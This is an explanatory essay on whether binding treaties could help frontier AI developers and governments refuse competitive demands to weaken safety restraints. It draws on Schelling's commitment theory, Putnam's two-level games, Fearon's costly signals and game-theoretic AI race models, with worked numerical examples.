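# Binding international commitments on frontier AI as a defence against competitive pressure

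## What are the competitive demands, and what counts as a binding commitment?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that run on them. Few companies can afford to build it. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are among the strongest in China. A common objection to proposals to limit how these companies train or release their models is that any company that holds back will fall behind rivals that don't. A treaty is one possible answer, since it would hold rivals to the same limit. As of December 2026 no treaty limits the training of frontier AI, so anyone judging this answer has to rely on theory, older treaties between rivals, draft treaties, and the results of voluntary promises.

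### Who makes competitive demands

The objection usually reaches a decision-maker as a competitive demand, meaning a request to drop or weaken a restraint on the grounds that a rival will gain if the request is refused. Much pressure for speed does not take this form. For example, a hospital may simply want a better model soon. Its request becomes a competitive demand if the hospital adds that another supplier will sell the same thing without the safety checks.

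Investors make such demands of firms, often without stating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices expect growth, and they can invest in a competitor instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its own stock listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expected public shareholders to make those decisions harder.

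A government can press a firm as its customer. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, the head of the US Department of War (2026), the former Department of Defense, told officials to arrange for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and to treat this as a primary criterion in buying. He also ordered them to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, and called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A firm that forbids some lawful military use then has to drop the rule or risk losing the contract to a firm without one. Staff can press too, since a researcher who finds the pace too slow can take scarce skills to a rival. (They can also leave because the restraints are too weak, so this pressure has no fixed direction.)

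Governments also face competitive demands, including from their own militaries. In the same memorandum, the Secretary wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a model behaves as its makers intend. Industry may object to rules that foreign competitors escape. Legislators can withhold consent to a treaty, and allies who rely on a country's technical lead may not want that lead to shrink. Some of the usual roles were reversed in September 2026, when, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, while President Trump dismissed the idea and Congress stayed divided.

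On February 24, Anthropic introduced a new version of its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In it, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This was part of its case for dropping an earlier pledge to pause, a change that Semafor reported. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so a developer can drop a restraint because of what it expects rivals to do.

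Trump gave the government's version on September 13, when a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). His tone has varied since. Reuters reported on November 9 that he had signalled openness to guardrails (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026), and Euronews reported ten days later that he had rejected global AI regulation (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

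Both statements rest on a disputable factual premise, that restraint by one side gives the other the lead. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises an argument that China's advances depend closely on the pace of American progress, so stronger regulation in the United States would slow both countries. If that is right, the demand is much weaker even without a treaty. But the argument works only while the rival is a follower, so it would do little to reassure a government that thinks the two are nearly level.

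### The ladder of instruments

An actor that wants to be able to refuse competitive demands can commit itself more or less firmly. A voluntary commitment is a public undertaking that its maker can change or drop without breaking the law. A binding commitment creates a legal duty, so breaking it is unlawful. Everyday usage is looser, and the instruments below are ordered roughly from the loosest to the most formal.

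| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can complain of a breach | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Normally nobody, in law | Anyone, but only in public | The speaker says something else |
| Voluntary commitment | Its maker, as a matter of reputation | Anyone in public; normally nobody in court | The maker issues a new version |
| Contract | The parties to it | The other party, in court or arbitration | Both parties agree, or one uses a termination clause |
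| Domestic law | The people and firms it covers within the state's reach | A regulator or prosecutor, sometimes a private claimant | The legislature amends or repeals it |
| Non-binding declaration between states | The governments, politically | Other governments, through diplomacy | A government disowns it or joins a new one |
| Treaty | The states that have consented | The other parties; a court only where the states have accepted one | The parties agree on an amendment; a party leaves on the terms allowed |

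The bottom of the ladder is less clear-cut than it appears in the table, because a state can bind itself by a statement alone if it intends to. In 1974 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that France's public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests had created a legal obligation. Companies cannot bind themselves this way under international law.

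Anthropic's policy is a voluntary commitment, and the company itself calls it "voluntary". Anthropic replaced the February version on April 2 and issued further versions on April 29 and May 26. These changes need not indicate bad faith, since the company always presented the policy as a document that would evolve. But Anthropic made each decision itself, so an investor or customer who wanted a different policy could ask the company for one. National law can still apply to such promises in limited cases. A firm that claims to follow a policy while secretly ignoring it may commit an offence by deceiving its customers or shareholders, but a firm that openly announces a weaker policy does not.

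A voluntary commitment stays voluntary even when several firms make it together. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding". Basu described a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, pointed out that it does not create legally binding rules. A signatory that skipped the audits would embarrass itself and might anger the president, but no other signatory could sue.

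Contracts create legal duties that can either support or remove restraints on a firm. A firm might promise an outside auditor access that it cannot later withdraw at will. The Department of War's "any lawful use" clause, by contrast, would legally require a firm to remove a restraint. Rival firms also cannot freely contract to slow down, because competition law in the United States and Europe restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce.

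Domestic law takes the decision away from the firm. Anthropic, for instance, can rewrite its own policy but not statutes such as California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, which it addresses in separate compliance documents. But a national law seldom covers the foreign rivals whose progress drives the competitive demand, and the firms it does cover can make the same argument to the legislature.

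The title of an agreement between states does not determine whether it is binding. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". The textbook *The Law of Treaties* explains that the test is whether the parties have expressed a will to be bound, so a "declaration" may be a treaty and a "pact" may have no legal force. The White House Accord falls outside the definition because firms signed it.

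If a treaty requires ratification, the formal act by which a state confirms its consent, a state that has only signed is not yet bound by the treaty's terms and must only avoid acts that would defeat its purpose (Article 18). A treaty creates no duties for a state outside it unless that state consents (Article 34). By default, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it (Article 40). This would matter for AI because a numerical limit on training could be out of date within a few years, and any party could then keep the old limit unless the treaty provided another way to update it.

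### A duty without an enforcer

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it "in good faith". Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). The United States signed the Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, but the Convention largely wrote down customary law that already bound states, as LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* notes. Under Article 27, a state may not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. A government that failed to keep a limit on AI training could not defend itself by saying that its legislature had refused to pass the necessary statute.

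Article 26 does not provide a means of enforcement. Only states, not companies, can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, and a state can bring a case only against another that has accepted the court's jurisdiction by special agreement, by a clause in a treaty or by a general declaration. More than 300 treaties contain such a clause, according to the court's *The Court at a glance*. A state that wins its case may turn to the UN Security Council if the loser ignores the judgment, but the United States and China each hold a veto there.

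A legal duty binds a state even when no court can rule on whether the state has breached it. The International Court of Justice affirmed this in *Legality of Use of Force* (2004), a case Serbia and Montenegro had brought against Canada, one of several it began in 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The judges decided that they had no jurisdiction and so could not say whether Canada had broken the law. But they recalled that a state remains responsible for its violations of other states' rights, whether or not the Court can hear the case.

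A treaty duty that nobody can enforce resembles a voluntary commitment in some ways, but it does change what the parties may legally do. If one side commits a material breach of a two-party treaty, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties entitles the other to suspend or end it. Under Article 62, a party can use changed circumstances as an excuse only if the parties did not foresee the change, it removes an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms what they still have to do. A rival's rapid progress in AI would probably not qualify, since fear of that progress would have led the parties to negotiate in the first place. A firm can rewrite its own policy without meeting any of these conditions. A government under heavy pressure might still refuse to comply with a treaty, but it could not treat its refusal as a policy update.

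### Training limits and deployment limits

What a commitment restricts matters as much as its legal form. A training limit restricts which models a developer may create. It might cap the computation used in a single training run, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb estimates this computation as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming that every parameter is used on every token. A deployment limit restricts what developers do with a model once it exists: whom they let use it, for what purposes and with which safeguards.

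Inspectors would look for different things in the two cases. Very large training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could find physical evidence of them, possibly before the model is finished. A developer could try to evade the limit by hiding chips or splitting a run between sites. It could also look for methods that get more capability out of the same number of operations, which need not break the rule.

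Public deployment is easier to observe, since anyone with an account can test whether a safeguard is working. But a developer may remove the safeguard for selected customers, or keep the model in-house. Under its February policy, Anthropic undertook to report on the risks of all its public models, but to report on internal models only where it judges that they could pose significant additional risks. At a minimum, this covers internal models doing "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Outsiders cannot check that judgement by opening an account. They would need something like an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within the firm and has access like an employee's.

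The two limits also attract different demands. Keeping a finished model off the market immediately costs a firm sales, so customers and investors will notice first. But the firm can still use the model to help build the next one, so this limit may do little to reassure a rival government. A training limit restricts the capability itself, which makes the limit more valuable to a rival but also makes secret cheating by that rival more frightening.

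### When a commitment makes a difference

A commitment might help a firm or government resist pressure in two ways. It might change what the firm or government does, by giving it more to lose if it yields or, if its rival is under the same limit, by making it less dangerous to refuse. It might also change what those applying the pressure expect, since an investor or general who is sure of a refusal has less reason to ask. One effect can occur without the other. For example, a minister may fully intend to keep a treaty, but generals who are certain it will collapse will keep pressing the minister to give way.

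Even a firm refusal may not end the pressure, because the party applying it can turn to whoever has the power to change the rule: the company's own management for a voluntary policy, the legislature for a statute, or the other parties for a treaty, unless the government can simply leave. The question for any proposed commitment on frontier AI is therefore when it changes what the actor under pressure will do, and when it changes what the party applying the pressure expects. Knowing the commitment's legal status is not enough to answer either part.

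## How can being bound make a refusal credible?

An extra option can hurt a person in bargaining, although in most decisions it does no harm because they can ignore it. If the other side knows that someone is free to give way, it has a reason to keep pushing, so a person who has lost that freedom may get better terms. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

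### Giving up the freedom to concede

Schelling's main example is a man buying a house. It is worth $20,000 to him, and he would like to pay $16,000. If he announces that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him, because both of them know he would pay more rather than lose the house. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price the house would cost him over $21,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can either sell for $16,000 or keep the house.

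The size of the forfeit matters. If it were only $1,000, the buyer would still gain by paying anything below $19,000, so the seller could keep pressing for a higher price.

Schelling thought governments used the same tactic, whether or not they meant to. If American negotiators are free to strike the best deal they can, their foreign partners may hold out, believing that the Americans would rather concede than end the talks. If a statute fixes the American position, and Congress clearly will not meet in time to change it, the partners gain nothing by pressing the negotiators. The statute only has to stay in force until the negotiation ends to have this effect.

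### Agents who cannot give way

An actor can also hand the decision to an agent. The agent may have instructions that are hard to change, like a buyer whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Or the agent may have different incentives. Schelling pointed out that an insurance company's threat to sue over a car accident is more convincing than a driver's, because the company has to protect its reputation for the next accident.

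Some everyday rules protect people by restricting what they can do. Schelling mentioned trucks with signs announcing that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, time locks on bank vaults, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it. A robber has little reason to threaten a clerk who can't open the vault. An AI firm could imitate the time lock by giving an outside body the sole authority to approve the release of a model. Customers would then have little reason to press the chief executive, who could not approve the release. But the arrangement offers little protection if the chief executive can dismiss the outside body.

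In diplomacy, the body that cannot easily give way is often a legislature. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game at two tables. Leaders bargain with each other at one, and at the other each needs approval from people at home, who may include legislators, ministries, unions or the armed forces. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would win this approval. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap, and a leader with a small win-set can refuse a concession by saying that nobody at home would accept it. During the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

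A country can make agreements too hard to approve at home. Requiring a larger majority rules out the agreements it likes least, so any deal it does reach will be better for it. But requiring unanimity may leave no deal that both countries can accept. A small win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home, also makes a leader's promises less reliable. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress failed to ratify the change. Putnam called this involuntary defection, since the negotiator breaks a promise without choosing to. A Senate that helps a president refuse to weaken the limits in an AI agreement could therefore also make it harder for the president to promise that the United States will join it.

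Putnam also argued that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able to claim convincingly that domestic pressure rules out a deal. If so, American negotiators could use this tactic more easily than Chinese ones. The difference is one of degree, because a deal may also need the approval of an undemocratic body. Putnam's example is the Japanese military, which had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

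### Costs paid up front and costs paid on yielding

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes commitments that change what an actor will do from expensive gestures that only show what the actor wants. Leaders make the first kind, called tying hands, by creating a penalty they will face only if they later back down, such as the anger of voters who heard them make a threat. They make the second kind, called sinking costs, by spending money immediately, for instance to mobilise troops.

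An AI firm that delays a model for six months of testing may convince a customer that it cares about safety, but the money the delay cost is gone whether or not the firm yields to the next demand. A fine for removing a safeguard is different, because the firm pays it only if it yields. Joining a treaty might work in either way. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied Fearon's distinction between these two kinds of cost to international bodies, which can influence states by creating commitments or by serving as costly signals. A government that joins a treaty it would have obeyed anyway signals something about its intentions, but the treaty does not change its behaviour.

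Fearon analysed a game-theoretic model of each kind of signal. In the model, leaders never bluff by sending a signal and then failing to respond to a challenge. They also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands brings a greater risk of war. The model is about threats to fight, so its results do not transfer directly to a firm that refuses a customer, but a similar trade-off is likely. A firm that cannot give way will win some arguments it would otherwise have lost, but it will lose some customers that a small concession would have kept.

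Later research has found mixed evidence that costly signals work, as Quek (2020) noted in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. In new experiments, Quek found that a cost payable on backing down made a promise more believable only when the cost was high. But what Quek called reducible costs, which the signaller pays in advance and can recover by keeping its word, helped even when they were low. A deposit that an AI firm would get back only if it kept a safeguard would be a cost of this kind. The experiments are a loose guide to how a defence ministry would judge a supplier, but they suggest that a token penalty may be no more convincing than a bare promise.

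### Excuse, price and bound rivals

A binding commitment can give an actor under pressure an excuse for refusing, add a penalty for yielding, or bind its rivals so that it loses less by refusing. One treaty might have all three effects, but each can also occur or fail without the others.

An excuse lets the actor blame someone else for its decision, and it can work without any penalty. Putnam gives the example of the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, the United States to free its domestic oil prices, and Japan to aim for 7 percent growth. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant throughout. His closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured, which his Finance Ministry, his coalition partners and the central bank would otherwise have resisted. An insider at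 Japan's Ministry of Finance, which had opposed the Japanese stimulus, attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics".

Schmidt used an agreement to do something, whereas a government would use an AI treaty to avoid doing something, but in both cases the leader can tell opponents at home that the matter was settled abroad. However, Putnam argued that foreign pressure succeeded at Bonn because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy. By the same reasoning, a treaty could help a minister who wants to keep a safeguard that the generals oppose, but it would give no useful excuse to a minister who agrees with the generals.

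A firm's own policy is a weak reason to refuse a request, since the firm can change it. A statute is harder to argue with, and it may even keep the request from being made. The "any lawful use" clause that the US Department of War wants in its AI contracts would not, on its own terms, cover a use that a statute had made unlawful, so a firm could sign the contract and still refuse that use.

The penalty for yielding is whatever the actor expects to lose by breaking the commitment, including fines, damages, other contracts and the trust of partners. Under the Bonn agreement, Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before President Carter decided on oil prices, so he could have kept the benefits and dropped his own promise. Yet virtually nobody on either side of the debate in his administration dismissed the promise as irrelevant, because breaking it would have had serious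 political and diplomatic consequences. The Bonn promises were political and had no treaty behind them, so a commitment can carry a penalty without legal force. The penalty then depends on how much the partners care about the commitment, and on whether they will still care when the pressure comes.

An actor loses less by refusing when its rivals are bound by the same rule. If every supplier has to keep the same safeguard, a customer cannot avoid it by switching suppliers, so threatening to leave gives the customer little leverage. This depends on the rivals keeping the rule, and in a two-player race each may be tempted to break it.

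### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and serve only as an illustration of how a price and bound rivals combine. A customer asks an AI firm to remove a safeguard that the firm has a legal duty to keep. The customer's business is worth *g* to the firm. If the firm yields, it keeps all of this business, but a regulator catches the breach with probability *q*, and being caught costs the firm *F*. If the firm refuses, the customer can move a share *s* of the business to a rival that is not bound. The two choices are then worth:

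- Yielding: *g* − *qF*
- Refusing: (1 − *s*)*g*

Refusing is better for the firm when (1 − *s*)*g* > *g* − *qF*, which simplifies to *qF* > *sg*. Here *qF* is the expected penalty for yielding, and *sg* is the business the firm loses by refusing. If *g* = 100, *q* = 0.5 and *F* = 80, the expected penalty is 40.

| Share that could move (*s*) | Refusing is worth | Yielding is worth | Better choice for the firm |
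|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | Yield |
| 0.4 | 60 | 60 | Either |
| 0.3 | 70 | 60 | Refuse |

When all the business could move, the refusal is not credible, because the expected penalty is 40 and the loss from refusing is 100. Better detection alone would not make it credible, because even certain detection would raise the expected penalty only to 80. At the existing rate of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 200. But if an agreement bound enough rivals to reduce *s*, the share of business that could move, to 0.3, the loss from refusing would fall to 30, and the original penalty would be enough. An agreement with modest penalties might therefore succeed if it covered most of the suppliers a customer could turn to.

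In the last row, the firm is only 10 better off refusing than yielding. A customer that badly wanted the safeguard gone could offer an extra 11, and the firm would then do better by yielding. So a refusal that is credible against an ordinary demand may not be credible when the customer offers more.

The customer's beliefs matter as well. If the customer thinks the regulator would catch only one breach in five, it will compare 16 with 30 and expect the firm to give in. It will keep pressing, even though the firm knows the true probability and will refuse.

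The formula omits the favour a chief executive may lose with the board by turning down a large customer. This loss would belong on the right-hand side, and a good excuse would reduce it. The formula also omits any value the firm itself places on the safeguard, which would make refusal more likely. It leaves out sunk costs because the firm has paid them either way. A government could make the same comparison, with *g* standing for a military or economic advantage and *F* mostly for the reactions of other states, but it would find both much harder to quantify.

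### What the other side has to know, and when

A commitment changes what the party applying pressure expects only if that party can see it. A seller who does not know about the house buyer's bet will hold out for more, and both may lose the sale. Schelling called a commitment that the other side cannot see and understand "a needless surrender of flexibility". He added that an actor can stake its reputation on standing firm only if others can observe the outcome. If a rule covers models that a firm uses only internally, a government customer may suspect that the firm has already made exceptions and ask for one as well.

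Whoever makes the commitment must also stand to lose a lot by reversing it. A firm can change a voluntary policy like Anthropic's without losing much, though each change may reduce trust in the firm. Loosely worded treaties can have the same weakness. Schelling warned that any visible loophole makes a threat less credible. According to Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, all alliance treaties since 1945 include flexible language that lets members stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. A broad national security exception in an AI treaty would probably have a similar effect. A defence ministry could ask its government to invoke the exception instead of breaking the treaty.

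Timing matters because the other side can make commitments too. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each able to make an offer final by signing it. If both sign before the post arrives, they are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale. Something similar could happen if a government announced that it would buy only from AI suppliers without usage restrictions, and a supplier then accepted a legal duty to keep one. Neither could retreat without embarrassment. Police officers when Schelling was writing avoided this problem by using numbered tickets they could not erase. If an officer wrote down the car's licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver had nothing to gain from a threat. A commitment made too late to stop one demand may still discourage later ones.

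### When being bound backfires

A party that binds itself alone may become weaker. In Schelling's house sale, the seller has no other interested buyer, but most customers for frontier AI have several possible suppliers. In the worked example, a firm facing *s* = 1 earns nothing if it refuses, and nobody is safer, because the customer gets a model without the safeguard anyway.

This is a serious problem for unilateral commitments, although *s* is not always close to 1. Customers may stay because they prefer the firm's model or because switching is expensive, but that protection would shrink as rivals caught up. A more durable answer is to make the commitment conditional on rivals accepting the same limit, as states did when they jointly agreed to outlaw the bribery of foreign officials. The rivals would need some assurance in return, which is another reason to make the commitment binding.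 Schelling noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. That right lets a company make promises that others will accept.

Even when the commitment covers rivals, whoever is applying pressure may try to change the rule. Schelling pointed out that the house seller could offer the third party in the bet a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. A contractual commitment like this often just moves the negotiation to different people. If the pressure comes from an AI firm's own government, that government may already have a large say over the rule.

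Moving the negotiation can still be useful. Schelling suggested that a buyer who bet with many people could make it too expensive for the seller to bring them all into the talks. He also imagined third parties whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. A treaty between many states resembles the many bets, because governments that may benefit from the limit would have to agree to any amendment. Lobbying all of them takes longer and is harder to hide than calling a chief executive. If a demand is urgent because a rival is about to move, a long delay may amount to a refusal. The protection is much weaker if a single government can leave the treaty quickly.

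Binding early can also lock in a bad rule. Reiter argued that states seldom tie their hands when they commit themselves to fight, because a leader who cannot back out may have to enter what he calls the wrong war. On this view, leaders accept the loss of credibility to keep their options open, and they tie their hands only in narrow circumstances and no more tightly than they must. An outdated cap on training computation could be a different kind of mistake, if it forbade harmless models while failing to cover dangerous ones built with less computation.

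Reiter limited his claim to commitments to go to war, and expected actors to accept tighter commitments when they value credibility more than flexibility. A badly chosen training limit seems easier to correct than a war, because the parties can agree on a new number. A government that believed a lead of a few months could decide a conflict would find the option of revising the limit less reassuring.

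Schelling's example of Congress suggests that a rule can be firm during a negotiation and open to change afterwards. States could fix a limit for two years and then review it, or let a technical body adjust the number under a procedure agreed in advance. Under either method, people who want a change can still save their efforts for the review or lobby the technical body. If changes required several months' notice or the rivals' consent, the parties could correct a mistake, but no single government could grant a change on the day somebody demanded it.

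## When does a promise from rivals remove the reason to race?

A rival's promise to hold back can remove the reason to race only for a government that would hold back too if it believed the promise. A government that mainly wants to lead may treat a rival's restraint as a chance to pull ahead. Game theory has a standard game for each case, and the two cases call for different treaties.

### Two games with the same choices

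Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their frontier AI programmes or race. In the illustrative payoffs below, the first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country would most like to race alone:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 either way, so A would race even if it fully believed B's promise to hold back. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A treaty helps only if cheating carries an expected penalty above 1.

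In the assurance game, each country would rather restrain alongside its rival than race alone:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraining is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing once *p* reaches 2/3. Reliable information about B may be enough to make A restrain, without any penalty. A penalty for racing would still help if A doubts B, since an expected penalty of 0.5 lowers the confidence A needs from 2/3 to 1/2.

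In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compared global AI competition to the stag hunt, an assurance game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no hunter gains by switching alone. Two countries that both prefer restraint can still end up racing, because each country's confidence in the other's restraint depends on what it thinks the other expects.

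In the prisoner's dilemma, a general demanding that a minister drop a limit can argue that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, the general has to argue that the rival will probably cheat, which inspectors might be able to disprove.

If both countries prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, neither wants the agreement. An article in War on the Rocks argues that verification cannot give countries a shared interest in restraint if they have none.

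### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

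If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. A higher *µ* means more safety, because cutting corners gains little when skill largely decides the race. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
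|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Halving the enmity would cut the 60 percent to 20 percent. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore reduce the danger even if it set no limit on training, as long as the teams trusted it.

Information makes the race more dangerous here because a leader who knows that a rival is close has a reason to cut corners on safety. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. And if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, since the winner is more likely to be a very capable team that felt no need to take chances.

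A treaty would have to be added to this model, because its teams choose their safety levels once and cannot react to one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, and warned that secrecy might make such agreements harder to reach. Their result is a reason to be cautious about publishing how capable each rival is, but it has less bearing on inspectors who report only whether a rival is keeping to a limit.

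### Promises with and without punishment

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues instead used evolutionary models in *To regulate or not* (2019) and several later papers. In these models, players in a population race against each other repeatedly, and strategies that earn more tend to spread. Some players always follow safety precautions and others never do.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models a race in which two players split a market worth *b* each round in proportion to their speed. A safe player moves at speed 1 and pays a safety cost *c*, while an unsafe player moves at a higher speed *s* and pays nothing. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Unsafe players risk a disaster, and in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) they may also be found out, and customers then reject their product.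 Han and colleagues found that when a player can win the prize quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win, which harms society.

The team then added promises in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), where two players can agree beforehand to act safely and a player who breaks the agreement is punished. The paper compares punishment in which the punisher loses 0.3 for each 1 the cheat loses with punishment in which both lose the same amount. Agreements backed by sanctions led to good outcomes for society in short races, whereas punishing every unsafe player could also stop risks that were worth taking. Joining is voluntary, but a player who joins and then cheats is punished, so the arrangement resembles a treaty more than a company policy. Without the sanction, an unsafe player could make the promise and lose nothing by breaking it.

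*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whose title is its main result, used a closely related game. In each round, a company earns 1 if both play safe, 2 if both play unsafe, 2.4 if it alone plays unsafe, and 0.6 if it alone plays safe. A race lasts nine rounds on average, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extended the game to more companies and had AI models play it. At the end of the race, an unsafe company may lose everything it has earned.

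The size of that risk determines which game the companies are in. Two companies that are always safe get 59 each over the whole race, including half of a prize of 100. Two that are always unsafe get 68(1 − *r*) each, where *r* is the chance of the loss. For the case where only one company is unsafe, we assume that each company sticks to its choice throughout, that the unsafe one takes the whole prize, and that the safe one never gets it. The unsafe company then gets 121.6(1 − *r*), and the safe one gets 5.4.

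| Risk *r* of losing everything | What the companies face |
|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both do better if both race |
| 13% to 51% | A prisoner's dilemma |
| 51% to 92% | An assurance game |
| Above 92% | Safety is best whatever the rival does |

Companies that agree on everything except the risk may need completely different agreements. The exact percentages depend on the invented prize. The example also assumes that a rival's accident cannot hurt a careful company. If whoever finished first could cause a disaster that ruined both companies, the last row would disappear, because a company could no longer protect itself by being careful alone. This shared risk is closer to the fear about frontier AI, and it makes a rival's promise more valuable.

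### Rivals who can watch and respond

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. If both men meant what they said, their companies were in something like an assurance game.

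A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate *β*. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with safety research.

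The outcome depends on how the disaster risk, averaged in a suitable way over a race, compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 1:

- Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so lasting restraint is not an equilibrium.
- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At a risk of 0.9, a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival who never will earns 0.3396, against 0.3448 from racing at once. If the rival would slow down in return, pacing pays better.
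- Above 1, pacing remains an equilibrium, but racing all the time does not, since a leader would gain from slowing down briefly even against a rival that never slows.

A believable promise matters most when risk is in the middle range. At low risk it is useless to the firms, even if the race isn't worth the risk for everyone else, because they count a disaster only as lost profit. Raising *g* to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research can make restraint possible at risk levels where firms would otherwise race.

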